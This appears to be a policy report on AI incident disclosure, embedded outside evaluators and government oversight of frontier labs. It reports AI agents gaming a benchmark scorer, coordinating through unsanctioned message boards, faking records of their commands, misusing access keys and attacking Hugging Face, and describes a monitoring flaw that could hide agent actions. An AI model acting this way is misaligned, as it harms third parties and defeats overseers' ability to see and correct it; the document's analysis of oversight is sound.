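The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator, set up a programme the next year to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts them from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts may phone the person who filed a report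 for details, and they remove names and other identifying facts before sharing it.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the fine or suspension for a person who sent NASA a report within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and the person's first in five years. This kind of leniency works in the model because people lose it if they stay silent for more than ten days.

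NASA has received well over 1.5 million reports and has used them to warn airlines, airports and manufacturers about confusing charts, faulty equipment and badly designed procedures. The reports' effect on the number of crashes is hard to isolate because aircraft warning devices and training also improved over the same decades. The reports can't be used to calculate accident rates, because people choose whether to send them.

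AI developers would find it much harder than pilots to report incidents anonymously. The United States has hundreds of thousands of licensed pilots, and a report of a missed altitude could come from almost any of them. It has only about five frontier AI developers. If each is equally likely to have filed a report, a reader has a 20% chance of guessing the source. If one technical detail rules out three of them, the chance rises to 50%, and engineers at a rival may be able to identify the source from that detail alone.

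Competition also gives developers more to lose from being identified. A developer that admits its agents escaped may lose customers to a rival, and the rival also learns something about what those agents can do. In aviation, a pilot who admits to a mistake loses no passengers to other pilots, and the admission does the airline little harm. Pilots also fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so one pilot's lesson often applies directly to another. AI developers keep their training methods secret, and a warning detailed enough to help a rival may reveal some of them.

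Aviation schemes protect individual people who report incidents, rather than airlines, and an AI scheme could do the same. Ines could then send a report to a neutral body without deciding on her company's behalf to disclose the incident. The body could combine several reports into one technical warning and delay it until the source was harder to guess. The delay would make the warning less useful, particularly because AI models change every few months.

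Such a scheme would suit near misses like hers better than the incidents in the table. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare break-in had possible criminal consequences and outside victims, who need to know who attacked them. Aviation's immunity doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. Confidential reports are most useful before there is a victim, when a developer could still fix the flaw quietly.

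### What developers publish by choice

OpenAI published its own reporting rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026, twelve days after the wiki story. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

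Incidents that affect other organisations go on this slow track, which has no deadline. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case, which OpenAI had known about for at least a month, was not among the six reports it published with the framework. If the case had gone on the twelve-day track on 12 August, the public would have heard about it by 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI told the agency.

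Delaying some public reports is reasonable, because attackers could exploit a flaw before its owner fixes it. For the same reason, companies should warn the owner quickly and privately. OpenAI promises an initial public notice "as soon as possible" in such cases, but a fixed deadline of a few days for telling the victim would have helped Australia more.

The six reports are still useful. They describe models that hid mistakes, used other people's access keys without permission and uploaded files so that they could cite them as sources. OpenAI warns that these are individual cases and don't show how often its models misbehave. It counted 27 instances of one model rewriting the summaries that guide its own work, but how worrying that is depends on the number of runs. One of the tests took place in October 2025, according to The Indian Express, while OpenAI says it observed all six behaviours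 in the previous six months. If both are right, at least four months passed before the company noticed the behaviour in that test.

Until then, OpenAI had often held such findings until it published a system card, the document that a developer releases with a new model to describe its tests and risks. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports. System cards work well for test results, which customers need when a model comes out, but poorly for incidents, because the public has to wait for a launch to hear about them. A model that never launches may not get a card at all. The most capable model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

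Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which give its own judgement of how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards are adequate. It can publish these without waiting for a product release. As with system cards, the developer chooses what to include, and readers can't tell from a report which incidents it left out.

Independent ratings reveal some omissions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. The study was done for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

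The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have improved greatly by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance (the rules for who makes decisions and who checks them), at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

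These scores measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework says, that the criteria check whether a commitment exists but not how good it is, and that the scoring involves judgement. Companies have also changed their frameworks. Anthropic, which scored highest, has since dropped its pledge to pause when its safeguards are inadequate. Stelling and colleagues had already found other commitments that companies weakened without explaining why.

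A rating can still start the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described. When every company faces the same 65 questions, readers can see a blank answer and know that the company withheld something it could have said. But the frameworks' vague language makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualify the most important steps, including a pause in development.

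SB 53 gives companies another reason to make vague promises. The law makes a large developer's framework binding, so a precise promise creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids. For example, a company that had promised to notify victims "as appropriate" could have sent the same email to Australia on the same date and claimed to have complied, even if the email would have missed a five-day deadline.

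## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Even when a developer reports every incident on time, outsiders have to take its word that the reports are complete. An independent evaluator can make that claim more believable because it doesn't sell the model and so won't lose customers by publishing bad news about it.

Suppose one new model in five has a serious hidden flaw, and every developer reports that its own model is safe. A customer learns nothing from such a report, so the risk remains 20%. Suppose instead that an evaluator finds 60% of these flaws, raises no false alarms and publishes everything it finds. After a clean report from this evaluator, the risk is about 9% (0.08/0.88). If the evaluator hides half of its bad findings, the risk after a clean report is about 15%. It is also about 15% if the evaluator is honest but the company lets it search only half the places where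 flaws occur. An evaluator's access and freedom to publish can therefore matter as much as its skill.

### Five levels of access

| Access | What it can reveal | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Abilities and faults that any customer could find | Bad publicity |
| Early model | Dangers that the company can still fix before release | Leaks about an unreleased product; a later launch |
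| Model without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its filters | Misuse or an escape during the test |
| Internal records | Whether the company's public account matches its own evidence | Loss of trade secrets; documents that could embarrass it in court |
| Employee-like access | Problems that nobody at the company has written down or thought to mention | All of the above, and less control over where outsiders look |

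An evaluation can combine several of these levels. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the final version and one without guardrails, read the model's unedited reasoning and received written answers to a questionnaire. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. Readers can reasonably trust that METR ran the tests, but can't be sure it was free to publish everything it learned.

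Internal records let an evaluator check a company's argument as well as its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could see what Anthropic's internal critics had written, although Anthropic chose which documents to share. In an earlier review, METR also interviewed key employees.

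METR has also compared companies, in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement about whether any company had removed information important to the conclusions. This lets readers judge how much any redactions matter without seeing what was removed.

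Outside evaluators have so far come closest to employee access at OpenAI in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and the company's laptops had to stay in the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. Someone testing only the model would probably have missed these flaws because they were in OpenAI's infrastructure.

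OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose redactions independently. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its role, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could examine such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wanted to know what had driven the agents' behaviour and how training had produced it. METR and OpenAI agreed terms for an investigation on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

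The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates the agreement covered, 26 June to 13 July. But agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

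The agreement left out several of METR's original questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The question about a pattern was an important omission because, according to ITPro, California's attorney general has since alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

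The investigators first had two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They also received about 1.2 million entries from the board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model behind most of the attack.

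They concluded that the attack grew out of attempts to cheat on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software by exploiting a particular flaw. Its creators estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that they shared a software store with other agents, and began leaving messages in it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

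According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously thought one or two agents were responsible. The investigation therefore changed the public understanding of the incident, although OpenAI published its own report the same day and might have revealed the scale without outside help.

To check how complete their evidence was, Wijk and colleagues traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so they put their coverage of the agents' actual activity at a little over 90%. Agents had faked the record of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

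The investigation's greatest weakness was that its three investigators could read only a small part of the evidence. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The investigators found no case of an agent lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed one. Their conclusions about how many agents took part in the attack are therefore more reliable than their account of what those agents were thinking.

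OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. Its private copy of the report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

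### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In private negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, one of the two people said.

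On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had offices, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted information.

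OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares the arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practice | Six people, close to employee level | Its own findings, after narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report | One narrow review | Only what Anthropic approves |
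| Faculty at Anthropic | Models' abilities, resistance to attack and intended behaviour | At an early stage; more limited than METR's | Less freedom than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; conversations with pre-approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Its findings, after redactions |
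| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, documents and researchers | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Embedded researchers | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised, but the OpenAI contracts don't match Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired in October in a dispute over outside contacts, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

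Apollo's terms show how limited access can prevent a finding from being published. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

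The narrow scope of the work is a larger problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied to NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects these relationships to deepen. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. A second Transluce study, with broader access, should follow in early 2027 and will be an early test of whether OpenAI acts on that expectation.

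The companies' announced terms cover publication but include no explicit right to alert a regulator. METR could publish a warning about Anthropic, but publication is a poor way to report a flaw that attackers could use at once. A contract could let evaluators report serious dangers confidentially to a named authority without asking the company first.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for this work, but it does accept free use of their models. Its investigators used about $400,000 of free credits in their six days at OpenAI. METR has other funding, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments it had received in the previous six months. Most evaluators can't easily refuse payment from developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC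 that the field still needs a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

Faculty has a clearer conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly, and its owner, the consultancy Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic itself expects evaluators to be independent, which would rule out owning Anthropic shares or taking its money. Faculty doesn't appear to meet this standard.

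OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that it values its independence. But an evaluator that might receive another such offer has a reason to stay on good terms with potential buyers.

An evaluator that takes no payment can still lose future access if it publishes bad news. Wijk and colleagues write with unusual openness that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected their judgement calls while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. This pressure would exist even if OpenAI made no threats. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, regardless of the first report's findings, would reduce it.

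The field is also small, and people move around within it. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Greenblatt has written research papers with Anthropic staff. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that evaluators who come from AI companies may still own shares in them, and that others may hope for a job there. Personal ties can help an evaluator, because former colleagues know where to look for problems and may speak more freely, but these ties can also make it harder to criticise a friend's work. Evaluators could publish their staff's shareholdings and recent employers, and agree not to join a company for a year or two after assessing it.

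### Lessons from auditors and nuclear plants

Financial audits can fail badly when the auditor wants to keep its client. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and it overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect their work. In 2023 the board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. However, inspectors often choose riskier audits, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts are wrong.

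The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution audits. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with 473 industrial plants. Under the usual system, each plant hired its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

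A central fund could work for AI too, with developers paying in and someone else assigning the evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult because so few organisations have the skills. Rechecking may also be harder, since a second team can measure smoke in a day but can't repeat months of work inside a company. Even so, the Gujarat results are a strong reason not to let developers keep choosing the evaluators they pay.

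After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they inspect each other's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and rate it. The institute keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer takes the ratings into account.

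Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how this worked at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The institute warned the owner about the plant for years with little result. In 1987 the government regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then wrote to the owner's board, and senior managers left. Peer pressure became much more effective once the regulator had acted.

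Emergency shutdowns at American plants fell sharply in the decades after 1979, but the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so the institute doesn't deserve all the credit. The system has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid, which neither government inspectors nor peer reviewers had noticed.

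AI developers have more reason than nuclear operators to keep rivals out. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, and an accident at any plant hurt them all by frightening the public. A frontier developer might also suffer from a rival's accident, but a visiting engineer from that rival could take home a valuable training method. Independent evaluators are therefore a better choice for AI than peers, provided a regulator backs them.

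### Laws that bring auditors in

State law can give evaluators some of that backing. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. Illinois has gone further by bringing outside auditors into its frontier safety law, SB 315. Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's Code of Practice also requires independent assessments in some cases.

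Two other California bills focus more on the auditors. The first version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would make AI auditors register with the state and give people a way to report misconduct by auditors. It doesn't itself require any developer to have an audit.

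A duty to hire an auditor works better alongside a register of auditors, which can keep companies from picking a lenient one. The register achieves little if nobody has to hire from it. SB 813 adds the risk that approved organisations will compete for customers by offering certificates that are easier to get. The state could limit this by rechecking a sample of their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

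### Security, cost and false assurance

Every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) said that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two of its outside partners. In some of these cases, safeguards had been deliberately lowered to measure what the models could do.

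Giving evaluators company laptops that stay on site reduces the risk of leaks without weakening the evaluation much. Two other measures the companies have discussed would do more harm. Having employees watch evaluators as they work could frighten staff who want to raise a concern. Barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time would protect secrets, but METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations could replace it.

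Outside evaluations have a small direct cost for developers. METR's investigators used $400,000 in credits, which is less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in a year, and the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. The larger burdens are the time senior researchers spend and a possible launch delay. Developers can limit the delay by letting evaluators work during training, as OpenAI plans to do with Goodfire, instead of in the last weeks before a release.

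A clean report may reassure people too much. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks have whole teams of them, and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as the security specialist Jacob Krell put it in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The tests themselves are also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says that results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave outside the test settings.

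More evaluators would help, but they still couldn't read everything. They can at least say publicly what they didn't examine. The report on the Hugging Face attack does this well, listing the questions it excluded and estimating how much evidence was missing. A company that advertises a favourable evaluation should have to publish the same information beside it. In the earlier example, readers could then tell whether a clean report reduced the risk to 9% or only to 15%.

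## What governments can see and demand

Governments can sometimes order a company to hand over records or withdraw a model, whereas an outside evaluator can publish a warning but has no such power. Officials learn about frontier models when companies voluntarily give them access, when a law requires companies to do so, or when officials investigate something that has already gone wrong.

| Route | What officials ask for | Who decides | What a refusal costs |
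|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Models before release, often with weaker safeguards | The company | No legal penalty, but possible trouble with the government on other matters |
| Law | Documents, access to a model, changes to it | The regulator, subject to the courts | Under the EU AI Act, a fine or the loss of the European market |
| Inquiry | Documents and testimony about past events | A legislative committee or an investigating agency | Bad publicity if the request is a letter; possible court action if it is a subpoena |

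### Testing agreements in the United States

CAISI, the American testing body, relies on developers' consent to test their models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their terms to fit President Trump's AI policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article counts these five companies as the major American labs and leaves out Meta.

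Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

A company that refuses testing breaks no law, but it may want the government's help. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said testing helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*).

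In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and to take down the announcement of the May agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing for the government. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and CAISI still wasn't publishing in November, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

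The instruction came while the administration was carrying out an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. The order creates another voluntary scheme, for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. A developer asks the government to assess a model against a classified benchmark.
2. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government systems, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
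3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids, banks and similar systems can strengthen their defences.

*White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026), a law-firm analysis, notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. Trump had cancelled the signing of a nearly identical order in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others lobbied against it. He said he didn't want to risk the American lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) adds that both versions rule out any compulsory licence or approval before release.

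The White House finished the detailed framework in August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It had still not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the participating developers had agreed to or whether they were keeping to it.

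### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI also depends on companies' consent. In August 2026 it reported on tests in which AI agents searched for software vulnerabilities. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report. These counts alone don't show that Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models, because it may have been used in most of the runs.

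Anthropic had paused its external cybersecurity tests by the end of August, but its models' break-ins at three organisations may explain the pause better than the British result does.

UK AISI did not get the next version, Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

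The US government later reversed the request. While it was in effect, a developer had to disappoint one of two governments, and its own government could do it much more harm than the other could.

Henry de Zoete, director of UK AISI, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that it could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". Such tests can indicate what other companies' models will soon be able to do, since rival models often reach similar capabilities within months. But safeguards differ between companies, so tests of Astra can't show whether Mythos 5.1's safeguards work.

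### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each of the six companies that signed it in September 2026 agreed to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
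- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent board committee to receive the results

Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord is not a law, appoints no government auditor and sets no common method of testing. None of the four commitments involves sending information to the government. The auditors report to the company's own directors, so officials may know no more than before about a signatory's models. A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty, though it risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

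The accord leaves room for stronger measures, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

At their meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories also agreed to announce by the end of the year how they will stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. CNA reports that their board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. These dates make a broken promise easier to notice. An outsider can ask whether a committee met, but would need to see the auditor's findings to know whether the controls work.

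### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission does not need a developer's consent. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on the EU market, mostly through the EU AI Office. The Act gives it four main powers:

- **Information requests.** The Commission can demand documents and other information by a deadline. It can fine a company for refusing, or for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
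- **Evaluations.** If the documents aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
- **Market restrictions.** It can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
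- **Fines.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

A fine of 3% of a company's annual revenue is about 11 days of revenue. A developer that expected a delay to cost more than that might prefer to pay the fine, if money were the only consideration. The power to take a model off the European market is therefore the stronger threat.

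The powers were only four months old at the start of December. The Commission would normally begin a case with written questions, which it can keep confidential, so outsiders may not see the first uses. A fine or a recall would be much harder to keep quiet, but it would come at the end of a procedure in which the company has a right to respond.

The Act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market. The Commission may have no authority over an internal prototype like the most capable model in the Hugging Face attack, even if it is more dangerous than anything the company sells.

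### An American order without a licensing law

The United States has no equivalent of these powers, but in June 2026 it used export-control law to restrict two models. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, inside or outside the country, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the wording the company gave IBTimes UK, reported in *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

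Anthropic disabled both models. The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

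Ghaffary and Eastland call this the most significant US government intervention in an AI company's operations up to then, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side described any technical changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the models were safer after the 18 days than before.

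The case shows that a government can back a voluntary system with compulsion. The limits of that power remained unclear, because lawyers doubted whether export controls can govern access to an AI model, and the department withdrew the order before any court had settled the question. Critics also said the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, which is a reason for officials to hesitate before using the power again.

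### What official inquiries have brought out

The Australian parliament's inquiry into OpenAI's Medicare break-in produced a dated record of the government's response, which revealed delays by both the government and OpenAI. A parliament can get papers from its own agencies fairly easily, but has less power over a company in San Francisco. The agency's papers could show when OpenAI's email arrived, but not what OpenAI's engineers had known in the weeks before they sent it.

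The US Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to produce documents before it brings a case. In September 2026 an official confirmed that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The commission usually keeps such investigations confidential, so unless this one ends in a lawsuit or a settlement, the public may learn little more than that it exists.

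Members of Congress have mostly sent letters. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October about the dismissed researchers were in the minority party and couldn't force an answer. Journalists had already revealed the employees' warnings about poor monitoring. The lawmakers' letters showed that OpenAI had not volunteered those warnings to Congress when it had the chance.

A committee chair has more power. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records for AI chip exports. They showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, according to Lau and colleagues. These records came from a government department, and Congress can get such records more easily than a company's.

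Democrats will chair the committees of both houses of Congress from January 2027, and chairs can issue subpoenas. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, has suggested there will be many. A company that ignores one risks a contempt vote and a court case. The party's oversight plans include examining how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

### Federal bills after the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House. Any safety law will therefore probably need either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes.

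At the start of December, no federal law required frontier developers to let the government test their models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main proposals.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
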